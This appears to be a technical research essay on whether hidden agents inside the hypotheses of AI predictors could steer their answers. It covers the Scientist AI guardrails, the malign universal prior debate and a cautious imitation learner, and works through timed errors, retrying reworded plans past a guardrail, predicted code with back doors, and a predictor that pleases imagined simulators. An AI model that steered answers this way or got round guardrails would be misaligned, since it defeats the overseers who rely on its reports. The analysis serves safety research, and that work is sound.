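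Whatever an agent wants, a theory must first specify that the agent exists and that it chooses the answers. Suppose this takes c bits, and the benign theory has prior weight m. A version with a k-bit agenda weighs m · 2^−(c+k). There are at most 2^k of these, so together they weigh at most m · 2^−c, which doesn't depend on k.

Adding up agendas of every length might seem to give an infinite total. It doesn't, because a description also has to show where the agenda ends. If no agenda's code is the beginning of another's, a standard result called Kraft's inequality says that the sum of 2^−length over all the codes is at most 1. The whole family therefore weighs at most m · 2^−c. If the data favour neither the benign theory nor its agent-steered versions, then

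w ≤ 1 / (1 + 2^c).

A fixed penalty of 20 bits would keep w below one in a million, and 10 bits would keep it below about one in a thousand. If the penalty is a single bit, as *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* suggested it might be, the bound allows w to reach one third.

Nobody has measured c. The format of the theories probably raises it, because each statement in a Scientist AI theory has only a few direct causes. An agent that chose the answers to many unrelated questions would have to be connected to many parts of the theory. But any good theory of human affairs already describes people who plan and deceive, and reusing that description for an agenda might add only a few bits. The bound also covers only agendas added to a benign theory. It does not cover, for instance, the simulated worlds Paul Christiano described in 2016, whose inhabitants work out the predictions themselves.

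The second reason is that an agenda should make a theory fit the data worse. This could matter far more than length. If a theory gives each of 1,000 observations a probability 1% lower than its benign rival does, its weight relative to the rival falls by a factor of about 23,000. But an agent that predicts exactly as the benign theory does until a decisive query arrives loses no weight this way.

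Bengio and colleagues reply that the network that estimates how well each theory fits has a fixed computing capacity, and that working out a long-term plan for a takeover would use capacity needed for accurate predictions. This should penalise an agent that plans all the time. But an agent could put off planning until it recognises an important query, which would take only one small check per query. The penalty also weakens as the network gets more computing capacity, which is supposed to make the system more accurate.

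### Whether the agents would push the same way

Agents with different goals might want different answers, in which case their influence would partly cancel. Suppose 1,024 agents share a mass of 0.01 equally, the benign answer is 0.5, and each agent answers either 0 or 1. If they all agree, the published probability moves by 0.005. If their answers are as unpredictable as independent coin flips, it typically moves by about 0.00016.

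How much they agree probably depends on the question. Bengio and colleagues cite an argument that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and gain power. Agents with very different goals might therefore all benefit from a yes if the question is whether people can safely supervise AI systems less closely. But if the question is whether it is safe to let one particular AI system run a power grid, an agent whose goals differ from that system's might see it as a rival and have good reason to report the danger. Since nobody can check the goals in advance, it is safer to assume full agreement, which the bound of w already allows for.

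### Dangerous predictors at each level of error

The argument about length concerns the hypotheses, but most of the 2026 paper is about the trained network, which will never match the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce, partway through or at the end, a network whose errors happen to add up to a harmful plan.

They start with a harmful event chosen by the designers, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor expects to raise the odds of this event by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with its guardrail in place, using it raises the odds of the event too far above what they would be if it never answered anything. The paper then sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which is zero for an exact copy of the posterior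 and grows as a predictor departs from it. At any point in training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band of loss before training, when the networks' settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous network is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, because if the dangerous fraction is below a limit in every band, it is below that limit overall. The hard part is showing that R_shell and C_bad are small.

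The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many matching errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. The guardrail would have to underestimate the risk 10,000 times. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

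Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative. It is reassuring almost entirely because it assumes that errors are independent, which the theorem does not. If a network can't recognise slow manipulation, it might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and the fraction of such networks could be closer to one in a hundred. In the paper's appendix, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous networks also stop being rare if the harmful errors lie in directions where networks can vary widely without changing the loss. And the argument offers little reassurance about a decisive query, where one error is enough.

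C_bad should be small if training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, a property the paper calls consequence invariance. The network trains on a fixed dataset, and no part of training depends on what happens after someone uses an answer. The usual way of training chatbots lacks this property because it rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

A toy example in the paper shows what this rules out. A number moves up or down one step at a time, under the same rules in both directions, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor that respects this symmetry can't push the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally hard towards −5. It could still push the number towards 0, which looks the same from both directions, so symmetry doesn't prevent all steering. The formal requirement applies to the training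 process, so individual predictors may still break the symmetry by making lopsided errors.

Without a direct incentive, training could still favour dangerous networks by accident, for instance if they were easier to reach from random starting points. The paper suggests checking whether anything the training process responds to, such as the slope of the loss, helps identify stand-ins for dangerous networks. Neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous networks in one band would disprove a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

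### When the posterior is the standard of safety

The theorem measures everything, including danger, against the posterior, so it doesn't constrain how much of the posterior's mass is agent-steered. Suppose the benign hypotheses have a mass of 0.4 and give a new piece of software a 0.30 chance of causing a disaster, while agent-steered hypotheses with a mass of 0.6 give it none. The posterior average is 0.12. A network that reports 0.12 has made no error relative to the posterior, and a guardrail that blocks only risks above 0.2 will allow the software. The paper's definition of a dangerous predictor doesn't cover this case, because it also uses the posterior to estimate the harm.

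Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume the missing premise, that a system using the exact posterior, with its guardrail, would be safe over its whole period of use. They say this doesn't follow from the guardrail approving each answer separately, because many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

They also offer informal reasons to trust the posterior. One is that most causal models don't contain the machinery for a difficult harmful plan, so a broad prior should give little weight to the few that do. This is close to the argument from length and faces the same question about how much extra length it takes to write an agenda into a theory.

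Another argument is that a hidden agent would be detectable if it came to dominate the posterior. It would appear in the predictor's explanations, and a predictor that assigned high probability to a malicious agent would predict harm and become more cautious. This works for a hypothesis that describes an agent accurately. For example, a theory that a criminal is tampering with the water supply predicts poisonings. But in an agent-steered hypothesis, the agent also chooses the answers to questions about harm and about the explanation for the data. If that hypothesis dominates, the predictor's answers to those questions come mostly from the agent.

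Reading the theories would be a better check. If a theory is written out in full as statements about causes, any agenda it contains must be described in those statements. This works only if the system writes out the relevant part of the theory and people recognise the agenda. The 2026 paper also requires future events to follow causal mechanisms that were already at work in the past, which excludes a theory in which an agent simply takes over next January. This requirement doesn't exclude the dishonest clerk in the shop, who has followed the same rule from the beginning and hasn't yet had a chance to profit from it.

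### Averaging over ten draws

For harder questions, the 2026 design uses a component called the Explainer instead of relying on the network's immediate estimate. The Explainer proposes a small set of unobserved statements that would help answer the question. The predictor estimates how likely they are to be true, the system draws truth values using those probabilities, and the predictor answers as if the drawn values were correct. The system repeats this several times and averages the results.

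Fornasiere and colleagues don't think the Explainer, which generates the statements, has to be trustworthy, as long as the predictor, which estimates their probabilities, is neutral. Arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose the question is whether a boiler will fail this winter, and the Explainer proposes the statement that its valve is worn. The predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.25, with a 0.9 chance of failure if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The average is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.30. If the Explainer had proposed a statement about the boiler's age instead, a consistent predictor would still give 0.30. A misleading choice of statements can therefore change the answer only if the predictor's probabilities are inconsistent or the system takes too few draws.

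Bengio and colleagues describe the set of statements as small but don't specify how many draws to average. That number matters if one of the statements amounts to an agent-steered hypothesis. The figures below assume w = 0.01 and independent draws in proportion to posterior mass.

| Draws averaged | Chance that the agent appears | Share of the vote from one appearance | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
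| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 33% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% | 2 in 10 billion |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | practically zero |

The 9.6% is 1 − 0.99^10. The agent's average share is 1% in every row, but with few draws it usually has no influence and occasionally has much more than 1%. A single draw is the same as sampling one hypothesis, and more draws bring the result closer to the exact average. With 1,000 draws, the agent's share would exceed 2% less than 0.2% of the time.

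Averaging ten draws is enough to prevent an agent with this mass from taking over an answer, but the agent can still change a close decision. Suppose every benign draw puts the risk of a plan at 0.30, the agent puts it at 0, and the guardrail blocks anything above 0.28. The exact average is 0.297, so a guardrail that uses it always blocks the plan. If one of the ten draws is the agent, their average is 0.27 and the plan goes through. Someone who kept rewording the plan to get fresh draws would succeed after about ten attempts on average.

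If the Explainer never proposes the agent-steered hypothesis, this extra variation doesn't arise. The agent's 1% then remains inside the network's own estimates, which should already be averages.

The world model may also fail to find many of the benign theories, which is harder to notice. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to exploring a mountain range with only an altimeter, where a high peak could be anywhere the explorer hasn't been. If the search finds all the agent-steered theories but only 1% of the benign mass, a true w of 0.01 becomes about 0.5 in practice, and taking more draws won't correct it. The researchers suggest giving the system every existing scientific theory as a candidate, which would at least keep it from missing the benign explanations people have already thought of.

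### Agents that every accurate hypothesis contains

The discussion so far has assumed that only some hypotheses contain the agent. If the agent really exists, every accurate hypothesis contains it, so averaging can't dilute its influence.

Suppose criminals have stolen a hospital's patient records, and the hospital asks the predictor whether they will publish the records if it refuses to pay. The gang always carries out its threats so that victims will expect it to. Every accurate hypothesis puts the probability at around 0.95, and so does the average. The gang's goals still determine the answer, even though no group of hypotheses pulls the average away from the others. The predictor will pass on the threat unless it gives a less accurate answer or the hospital doesn't ask, and the hospital may need to know.

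The danger is greater when the user wants the agent's own work. Suppose someone asks what code a certain AI system would write for a task, then runs the predicted code. An accurate prediction includes any back door that system would have added. This can happen without any hypothesis being false or malicious.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents "without being one". The distinction is sound, because a predictor can forecast that the gang will publish the records without preferring that outcome. Such a predictor won't bias its answer to help the gang, but the gang can still influence the hospital through a true answer. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a similar worry about honest advice, that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might list steps that include building an AI agent.

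Some of the design's other restrictions help more. One is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, for which Bengio and colleagues cite Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023). This removes an agent's incentive to behave in a certain way just to influence the prediction. It wouldn't help the hospital, because the gang is responding to the refusal to pay and would do the same without a forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should refuse questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. They propose this mainly to prevent misuse, but it would also stop users from asking for another system's code. The guardrail can't follow the same rule, because it often has to predict how people and other AI systems will react before it can tell whether an action is harmful.

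Publishing only probabilities also limits what a real agent can do. If the user writes the statement and the system returns a number, the agent can affect only that number, whereas in a thousand words of text it could choose every word. Users could easily remove this limit. Bengio and colleagues point out that the predictor could, in principle, do the job of a language model, because a user could ask how likely each possible next word is. A user who drew a word from those probabilities, added it to the query and asked again would be generating text one word at a time, and a real agent might be choosing the words.

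## The universal prior, where agents might hold most of the weight

The designers of the Scientist AI predictor expect agent-steered theories to have little weight, because writing an agenda into a theory takes extra bits. Paul Christiano's 2016 essay *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* argues that agents would instead hold most of the weight in the universal prior, because the programs containing them are short.

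The predictor is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964. It takes an exact weighted average over every possible computer program, so it shows what averaging alone can do. Agents with a posterior mass of w can still move a probability by at most w, but if w is 0.999, they can move it almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Every program is a hypothesis

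The universal prior is defined over programs written in 0s and 1s in some chosen programming language. Each program that prints a string of bits is a hypothesis about the data, with a prior weight of 2^−length, the same rule as in the Scientist AI design. The prior probability of a string is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of someone who has seen 0101 and wants to predict the next bit. The probability that it is 0 is the total weight for 01010 divided by the sum of the total weights for 01010 and 01011.

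Nobody can do this exactly, because there is no general method for determining whether a program will ever print another bit. The definition also ignores running time, so a program that needs a billion years to print its first bit gets the same weight as an equally short one that prints it immediately.

The programs contain no randomness, so each one gives the next bit a probability of either 0 or 1. One wrong bit eliminates a program, and the odds between any two remaining programs depend only on their lengths. A program ten bits shorter than the only other one remaining has odds of 1,024 to 1, or a posterior mass of 0.999. So w depends on the lengths of the agent-steered programs that match the data, compared with those of the benign ones.

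### How agents could come to write the predictions

Suppose the task is to predict what a particular person will type next. An obvious benign program simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then picks out that person's typing. Xu thinks the code for the simulation may be quite short, even shorter than code for simulating Earth alone, because the universe started in a simpler state than Earth did. Picking out the typing takes more bits. Selecting one planet from 10^22 takes 73 bits, and selecting one second since the Big Bang takes another 59. The program must then find the person and the keyboard and turn physical keystrokes into bits.

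A roundabout program might be shorter than a direct one. Xu illustrates this with an imaginary programming language that deletes every character unless the programmer types it ten times in a row, but leaves text in quotation marks alone. Writing a long program directly in this language takes ten times as many characters as in Python, but the language keeps Python's command for running quoted text as code. The shortest version of almost any program therefore uses that command to run normal Python in quotes. If the new language had any safety features, nearly every short program would bypass them. In Christiano's argument, the bypass corresponds to a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

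Such a universe could have a very short program. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. People competing to write the shortest code have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals, for a total of about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are a guess, since nobody has found a pattern that leads to intelligent life.

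Suppose life evolves there and produces agents who control much of their universe. They study its physics and find that a very short program could generate their universe. If anyone elsewhere uses the universal prior, that program is among the hypotheses. What it prints depends on which part of the universe it reads, and the agents may be able to control that part. Xu describes how people could do the same. One possible program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move iron to and from the Moon would control its predictions. This program has hardly any weight because it is long, so agents would look for the places that the shortest reading instructions pick out.

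The agents then work out who uses the universal prior to make important decisions, simulate those users, and copy the data the users have seen into the chosen places. A program that reads the copy matches the data bit for bit and keeps its weight. When the users face a decision the agents care about, the agents write down something false. For example, if the users want to know what program to run next, the agents could supply one that recreates the agents in the users' world.

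According to Xu, a program that predicts correctly and then turns malicious doesn't need extra length for an instruction to turn. It contains a universe and a rule for reading it, and the universe's inhabitants make the plan themselves. The fixed penalty for attaching an agenda to a benign theory, which might keep w small in the Scientist AI predictor, therefore doesn't apply here.

### Counting the bits

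Let P be the number of bits needed to describe our physics and L the number needed to locate the data in our universe. The benign program has a weight of 2^−(P+L). Let U be the number of bits needed to describe the agents' universe and R the number needed to describe the rule for reading it. The agents also have many possible targets, so only a share t of their output copies this data. Their weight is t · 2^−(U+R).

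If the agents copied every data stream in proportion to its weight under the universal prior, t would be 2^−(P+L). Their programs would then have only 2^−(U+R) times the benign program's weight, or about one part in 3 × 10^38 using Xu's 128 bits.

But they have no reason to imitate everything. Most data streams record something like the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, and nobody uses them to decide anything. Suppose the streams that inform important decisions have one part in 2^S of the prior's weight. Agents who copy only those streams raise t by a factor of 2^S, and their odds against the benign program become

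2^(S − U − R).

The agents hold most of the weight if S is larger than U + R, meaning describing their universe takes fewer bits than they save by ignoring unimportant data.

Xu estimates parts of S. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many versions of the universal prior, and agents would target users whose version gives the agents' own universe a short program. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these come to 30 to 40 bits, far below 128. This total excludes the saving from ignoring data that nobody reads, which could be much larger. Xu also suggests that it would take at least a megabyte of data to show that someone is using this version of the prior for an important decision. That figure can't be used directly as an estimate of S, because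 a megabyte of raw data may follow from a very short description, and Xu admits that the reasoning may be partly backwards.

A benign program could use a short description too. It could search our universe for data that someone is using to make an important decision, and print that. If defining such data takes D bits, this program saves the full S bits but uses D bits for the definition, so the agents also need U + R to be smaller than D. Wyeth (2025) makes this point about intelligence in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, arguing that if a program could simply include a definition of intelligence, pointing directly at the predictor would be simpler than going through another universe.

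If U + R = 128 and S is large, the agents' odds are one in 268 million when D is 100 bits and 4 million to one in their favor when D is 150 bits. The two definitions differ in length by only about six bytes, and nobody can estimate the length of such a definition that precisely.

### Importance weighting

The agents choose their targets for importance, giving up weight where it is useless to them and gaining it where it matters. This importance weighting also works without other universes or a universal prior, and it can make a negligible w dangerous.

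Suppose someone might consult a predictor at any one of a million moments, ten of which are decisive. The benign hypotheses treat every moment as equally likely. In the agent-steered hypotheses, simulators reproduce only the ten decisive moments. The prior odds on the agent-steered hypotheses are one in a million. Now suppose a query arrives at a decisive moment. The agent-steered hypotheses gave that moment a probability of one in ten, which is 100,000 times the one in a million that the benign hypotheses gave it. The odds rise to one in ten, and w to about 0.09. If the query arrives at any of the other 999,990 moments instead, w drops to zero.

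More generally, let f be the total probability of the decisive moments under the benign hypotheses, and let w₀ be the agents' mass before the query. If the agents put all their weight on those moments in the same proportions, their mass at a decisive query is

w = w₀ / (w₀ + (1 − w₀) · f).

To keep w small at the decisive moments, w₀ has to be much smaller than f, which is harder the rarer those moments are. If f is one in 100,000, a w₀ of one in 100 million makes w 0.001. Averaged over all the queries the predictor expects, w still equals w₀, so a test on a few thousand ordinary queries would probably show no sign of the agents.

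The agents gain this weight only if the predictor counts being asked this query as evidence. The universal prior does, because the question is part of the string that its programs have to print. Many other systems take the question as given. A system that labels photographs usually estimates how likely each label is for a given photograph, not how likely it was to receive that photograph. No hypothesis can gain weight in such a system by predicting the question, so w in the example would stay at one in a million. The agents could still save their false answers for the decisive moments, but each answer would move the published probability by at most a millionth.

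Taking the question as given loses some accuracy, because it ignores what the fact that someone asked reveals. If someone phones a pharmacist to ask for the antidote to a rare poison, the call is evidence of a poisoning. A question's wording can also still shift weight towards the agents. The Scientist AI predictor limits this by rejecting questions with extremely improbable conditions.

### Whether enough data drives the agents out

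A review published with Xu's essay objects that the universal prior's total log loss can exceed that of any program by no more than the program's length in bits, so agents who keep making false predictions lose their weight. The review concludes that the agents' influence must disappear if the predictor sees enough data before anyone asks it anything, though nobody can compute how much is enough.

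According to a reply to the review, agents can get around this by lying only on important decisions whose right answers the predictor never learns, provided the agents can recognise these decisions. But according to the same reply, the agents wouldn't matter much if every important decision came with feedback and enough time to recover from a mistake.

Even with feedback, the guarantee allows one very bad answer. If the agents' programs hold 0.999 of the weight, they can add about ten bits to the average's loss, enough to make it give the correct answer a probability of one in a thousand on a single query. The feedback then eliminates every program that took part, but if that query was decisive, the agents already have what they wanted. In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one person relied on bounds of this kind, and another offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how such bounds could rule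 out agents who time their errors.

The guarantee also assumes that some program could generate the data. No program could do so if the world responds to the universal prior's predictions, because no program can compute the prior. The review acknowledges that the guarantee fails in that case. People usually consult a predictor so that they can act on its predictions, and their actions can then affect the data.

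Wyeth has a different reason to think the agents would lose weight over time. A hypothesis in which simulators intervene has to specify when they do it, and each important moment that passes normally rules out the versions that placed the intervention there. Only about two million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so the moments with short descriptions eventually run out. Wei Dai, in a comment that Wyeth quotes, had argued that simulators could keep their weight up by repeatedly starting again from an up-to-date copy of the real world. Wyeth considers the counting argument sound but grants that the agents would lose weight slowly. They could retain some influence for many years, particularly around important moments.

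### Whether the agents can know what to write

The inhabitants of a program can't see what it prints. They can study their physics, but nothing in their world shows which cell the program reads, or whether it prints a lit cell as 1 or as 0. Christiano replies that they can guess, and that their guesses only have to succeed more often than a random reading rule picks out one particular keyboard, which someone built without considering the underlying program. They can also write in many places at once.

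Xu responds similarly to the related objection that the shortest reading rules start at the beginning of time, before any agents exist. Xu replies that the benign program also has to skip most of history to reach the right keyboard.

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a harder problem, which is that the agents can't simulate anybody who uses the universal prior. They live inside a computer program, and no program can compute that prior. They can at most simulate someone who uses an approximation, and it isn't obvious that studying the approximation would tell them how to influence decisions based on the universal prior itself.

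The approximation would also have to run the program that contains the agents, so their simulation would include a copy of their own universe. The copy would run more slowly than the original because the simulation has so much else to compute. By the time the agents saw the copy reach the moment when the user reads their output, that moment would be far in their own past.

Anyone who wants answers in a reasonable time will prefer fast programs, and a program that has to simulate a whole universe until life evolves is extremely slow. So the agents may have hardly any influence over the methods people use, even if they can influence the universal prior, which nobody can use.

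One commenter replied that an expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and take advantage of it, without simulating the government or the other nine. Chess programs face an opponent who is reasoning about them, and they handle this by treating moves far ahead very crudely. nostalgebraist replied that even a small approximation fails for some problems. Air flowing past a wing forms a thin layer at the surface that behaves differently from the rest, and a theory that omits this layer gets important effects wrong, however thin the layer is. Predicting a prior that contains one's own predictions might be a problem of this kind. The commenter agreed that this was the crux but thought, without much confidence, that it probably wasn't such a problem. Another participant asked for a formal model of the situation, but nobody in the discussion had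 one.

One argument from the same discussion is that agents might choose not to interfere if they use the universal prior themselves to work out which program they live in. If they all reason alike, an agent that decides to manipulate others is in effect deciding that others will manipulate it. Manipulation takes effort and leaves them all worse off, so they might all refrain, and the prior would be safe to use. Xu considers a similar symmetry but notes that it breaks down if the inhabitants of some universe start using the prior without realising the danger.

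### The argument without the universal prior

Several of these doubts depend on the predictor being impossible to build. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that Christiano's argument depends little on Solomonoff induction (prediction with the universal prior) and that a more general argument can replace Christiano's.

Another review of Xu's essay reaches a similar conclusion through a story. A being with no memories wakes in a chalk circle, and seven wizards tell it they have summoned it to save their world. It is very intelligent and soon understands the laws of that world, but it can't explain why it is the summoned being rather than, say, a milkmaid. It works out that many simple universes contain civilisations with a reason to simulate the summoned being in particular, because its decisions matter. It concludes that it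 is probably in such a simulation and tries to please the simulators instead of the wizards.

According to the review, this reasoning requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that have to account for the reasoner's own observations, and enough intelligence to estimate what simulators would want. The reasoner doesn't need unlimited computing power, because it thinks about the simulators in general terms without running their universe. If that is right, replacing the universal prior with something practical won't necessarily remove the problem.

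But the being has to trust a long chain of speculation. One commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% sure of any such argument, given the doubt about whether to reason that way at all. The reviewer replied that people react this way because they know so little about what simulators would do. The reviewer thought it would be reasonable to believe a theory about simulators if only that theory explained the exact values of physical constants.

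A reasoner of this kind also has to decide how to count copies of itself. If it gives equal weight to every being with its observations, and there are a thousand simulated ones for each real one, then w is 0.999. The number of simulations matters less under the universal prior, because the weights of all the rules for reading a given universe add up to at most 1, and all the simulations in that universe share this total. As a commenter on Wyeth's essay notes, running a trillion simulations instead of one doesn't multiply the weight by a trillion.

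### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument, holding that reasoning with the universal prior is correct. On this view, if the prior assigns a high probability to being in a simulation, people should too, and acting on that justified belief isn't falling for an attack. Conversations at a conference in 2025 led Wyeth to give up part of this position.

Everyone who uses a predictor knows that it is a physical device and that somebody attached the sensors that supply its data. The universal prior doesn't include this knowledge. Its weights don't favor data from a predictor's sensors over data from inside a star, so a benign program needs bits to specify a device that makes predictions. The agents' programs don't need most of those bits, because the agents copy only the data of decision makers. The agents are exploiting a mistake in the prior, and someone who doesn't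 make that mistake needn't accept that they hold most of the weight.

Wyeth compares this to an argument for the existence of God. A person is surprised to be a thinking being and not a rock, infers that a thinking creator wanted them to exist, and decides to obey the creator in case it punishes disobedience. The surprise is misplaced because only a thinking being could be surprised.

The number of bits the agents gain from the mistake is hard to estimate. Wei Dai supposes in a comment that the two universes share the same physics. Each hypothesis then consists of that physics, some starting conditions and a pointer to either the real planet or a simulation of it, and the two could need nearly the same number of bits. Wyeth isn't sure whether the benign program needs more bits to specify a predictor than the agents' hypothesis needs to specify the physics of their universe, but argues that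 it can't need many more, because intelligent life spreads through the whole of the agents' universe and a description of that universe therefore already includes most of a description of intelligence.

Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice, because the agents' influence depends on so many conditions. Their universe has to be simple and has to produce intelligent life fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, as Xu says, but most don't. The agents also need a great deal of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical error. They may also have to coordinate with rivals they can't fully simulate. And the predictor has to be able to work out, or at least estimate, what they want.

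### What would make the weight small

If the agents benefit from a prior that treats predictors as unlikely, the review with the wizards recommends using hypotheses that give the laws of physics without a separate rule connecting the world to the predictor's data. The agents then can't gain by making that connection simple to specify. The reviewer expects this to remove their "astronomical" advantage but not to eliminate the agents. According to a reply, this may not be enough. A predictor that acts only when nearly all its weight agrees offers no protection if the agents hold more than 99.9999999% of that weight, so the benign hypotheses would have to be within about 30 bits of the agents' hypotheses.

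Xu suggests using a precise historical detail to choose the programming language. Agents who couldn't predict the choice would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain by targeting users whose language suits them. This helps only if the history is hard to simulate and the agents in different universes can't cooperate.

Another option is to penalise running time, for instance by taking off one bit of weight for each doubling. A program that runs for 10^60 steps would lose 199 bits, which should rule out most universes that have to evolve their own agents. But an exact simulation of our universe would incur a comparable penalty. This would leave fast approximations, and Xu cites an argument by Evan Hubinger that a fast program can find and run other programs that nobody selected for speed, some of which might be malign. A steeper penalty on length would increase the agents' share of the weight if their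 programs are the shorter ones, as Christiano argues.

The disputed premises have very different effects on w. Doubts about the agents' motives matter only if the contest is close. If only one civilisation in a thousand interferes, its programs lose ten bits, which would cancel a ten-bit lead but hardly change w if the lead were 50 bits. The agents have a lead only if U + R is smaller than D, and nobody knows how to measure this. If Wyeth is right that D can't be much larger than U, any lead is small, but the agents could still be far behind. If nostalgebraist's doubt is correct and nobody inside a program can work out what to write, these agents have no influence, however short their programs are.

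Even if we are 99% sure that agents don't hold most of the universal prior's weight, there is a 1% chance that they control nearly every answer a universal predictor gives. A predictor whose agents were known to hold a weight w of 0.01 would be much safer, because they could move each probability by no more than 0.01. Averaging over programs protects against uncertainty about which program is right, but not against uncertainty about whether the prior itself favours agents.

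## An imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree

Agents that hold 99.9% of a predictor's weight can move its weighted average almost anywhere. They have far less power over a learner that takes each action with the lowest probability any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and otherwise asks a person what to do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes such a learner, which imitates the person it asks, called the demonstrator. Most of the debate about this design is over how often the learner would have to ask.

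### The lowest probability any plausible hypothesis gives

A hypothesis here gives a probability for each action the demonstrator might take next, given everything that has happened so far. The imitator updates its weights on the hypotheses only when it sees the demonstrator choose an action. Its own actions don't count as evidence, so they can't commit it to one hypothesis the way a language model's own words can.

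At each step, the imitator ranks the hypotheses by posterior mass and keeps a top set. A hypothesis is in this set if its mass is at least α times the combined mass of itself and everything ranked above it, where the designers choose α. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns to it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator, who then chooses the action for that step.

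Suppose the imitator is learning from a vet's receptionist who decides what to offer each caller, and three hypotheses are in the top set.

| | Appointment today | Appointment next week | Advice by phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Lowest value | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The lowest values add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks the receptionist 20% of the time. If hypothesis 1 is true, callers get an appointment today with probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62, close to the receptionist's own 0.6.

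If we add an agent-steered hypothesis that gives probability 1 to a fourth action, deleting the patient records, that action's lowest value is 0 because the true hypothesis gives it 0. The other three actions now also have a lowest value of 0, since the agent's hypothesis rules them out. The imitator therefore asks the receptionist and does not delete the records.

The agent can still influence the choice between actions that the demonstrator might take. If the receptionist would choose each of two actions half the time, the agent can assign probability 0 to the first and 1 to the second. The lowest probabilities are then 0 and 0.5, so the imitator asks for help half the time, and the second action happens with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. If the imitator asks with probability θ, no action can become more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. An action's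 probability can therefore at most double, and an action the demonstrator would never take stays at zero.

This limit doesn't depend on the agent's mass, provided that the true hypothesis is in the top set. It is the same for an agent with a mass of 0.999 as for one with a mass of 0.01.

### Keeping the true hypothesis in the top set

Suppose ten billion hypotheses have equal mass. The nth in the ranking then has 1/n of the combined mass of the first n, so a cut-off of 1/10,000 keeps exactly 10,000 hypotheses. The true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If it is excluded and all the false hypotheses predict the same wrong action at some step, the imitator takes that action without asking. With a cut-off of one in ten billion, the imitator would keep every hypothesis and ask.

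Cohen and colleagues assume that the imitator's hypotheses include the true one, with positive prior probability m. They prove that the chance of the true hypothesis ever leaving the top set is at most α/m. If m is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that chance is at most one in a thousand.

A hypothesis outside the top set must have a posterior mass below α, so the true hypothesis can drop out only if the inverse of its mass exceeds 1/α. That inverse starts at 1/m, where m is the true hypothesis's initial mass. Bad luck can raise it, but it never rises on average. Because it is also never negative, a standard inequality implies that the true hypothesis has at most an α/m chance of ever dropping out.

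A lower α is therefore safer, but it lets more hypotheses into the top set, up to 1/α of them, and each can cause a request. The designers also have to estimate m, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to do so. They concede that in many settings the collection won't include the true hypothesis, because a computer model of a person is never exact. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that presents the paper, Cohen (2021) points out that a predictor of the whole world may have to model itself, a difficulty that imitation avoids because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models.

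### What the main theorem guarantees

Harm often comes from a series of actions, so the main theorem concerns whole runs. It takes any bad event that could happen within t steps and compares its probability p when the demonstrator acts throughout with its probability q when the imitator runs instead and the truth stays in the top set. The environment and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way whoever took it. The proof then gives

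q · exp(−K / q^(1/3)) ≤ p,

where K = (t² · s)^(1/3), s = A · (24/m + 12) / α³, and A is the number of possible actions. If p shrinks towards zero, q has to shrink towards zero too. An event that the demonstrator would almost never cause is one that the imitator will rarely cause.

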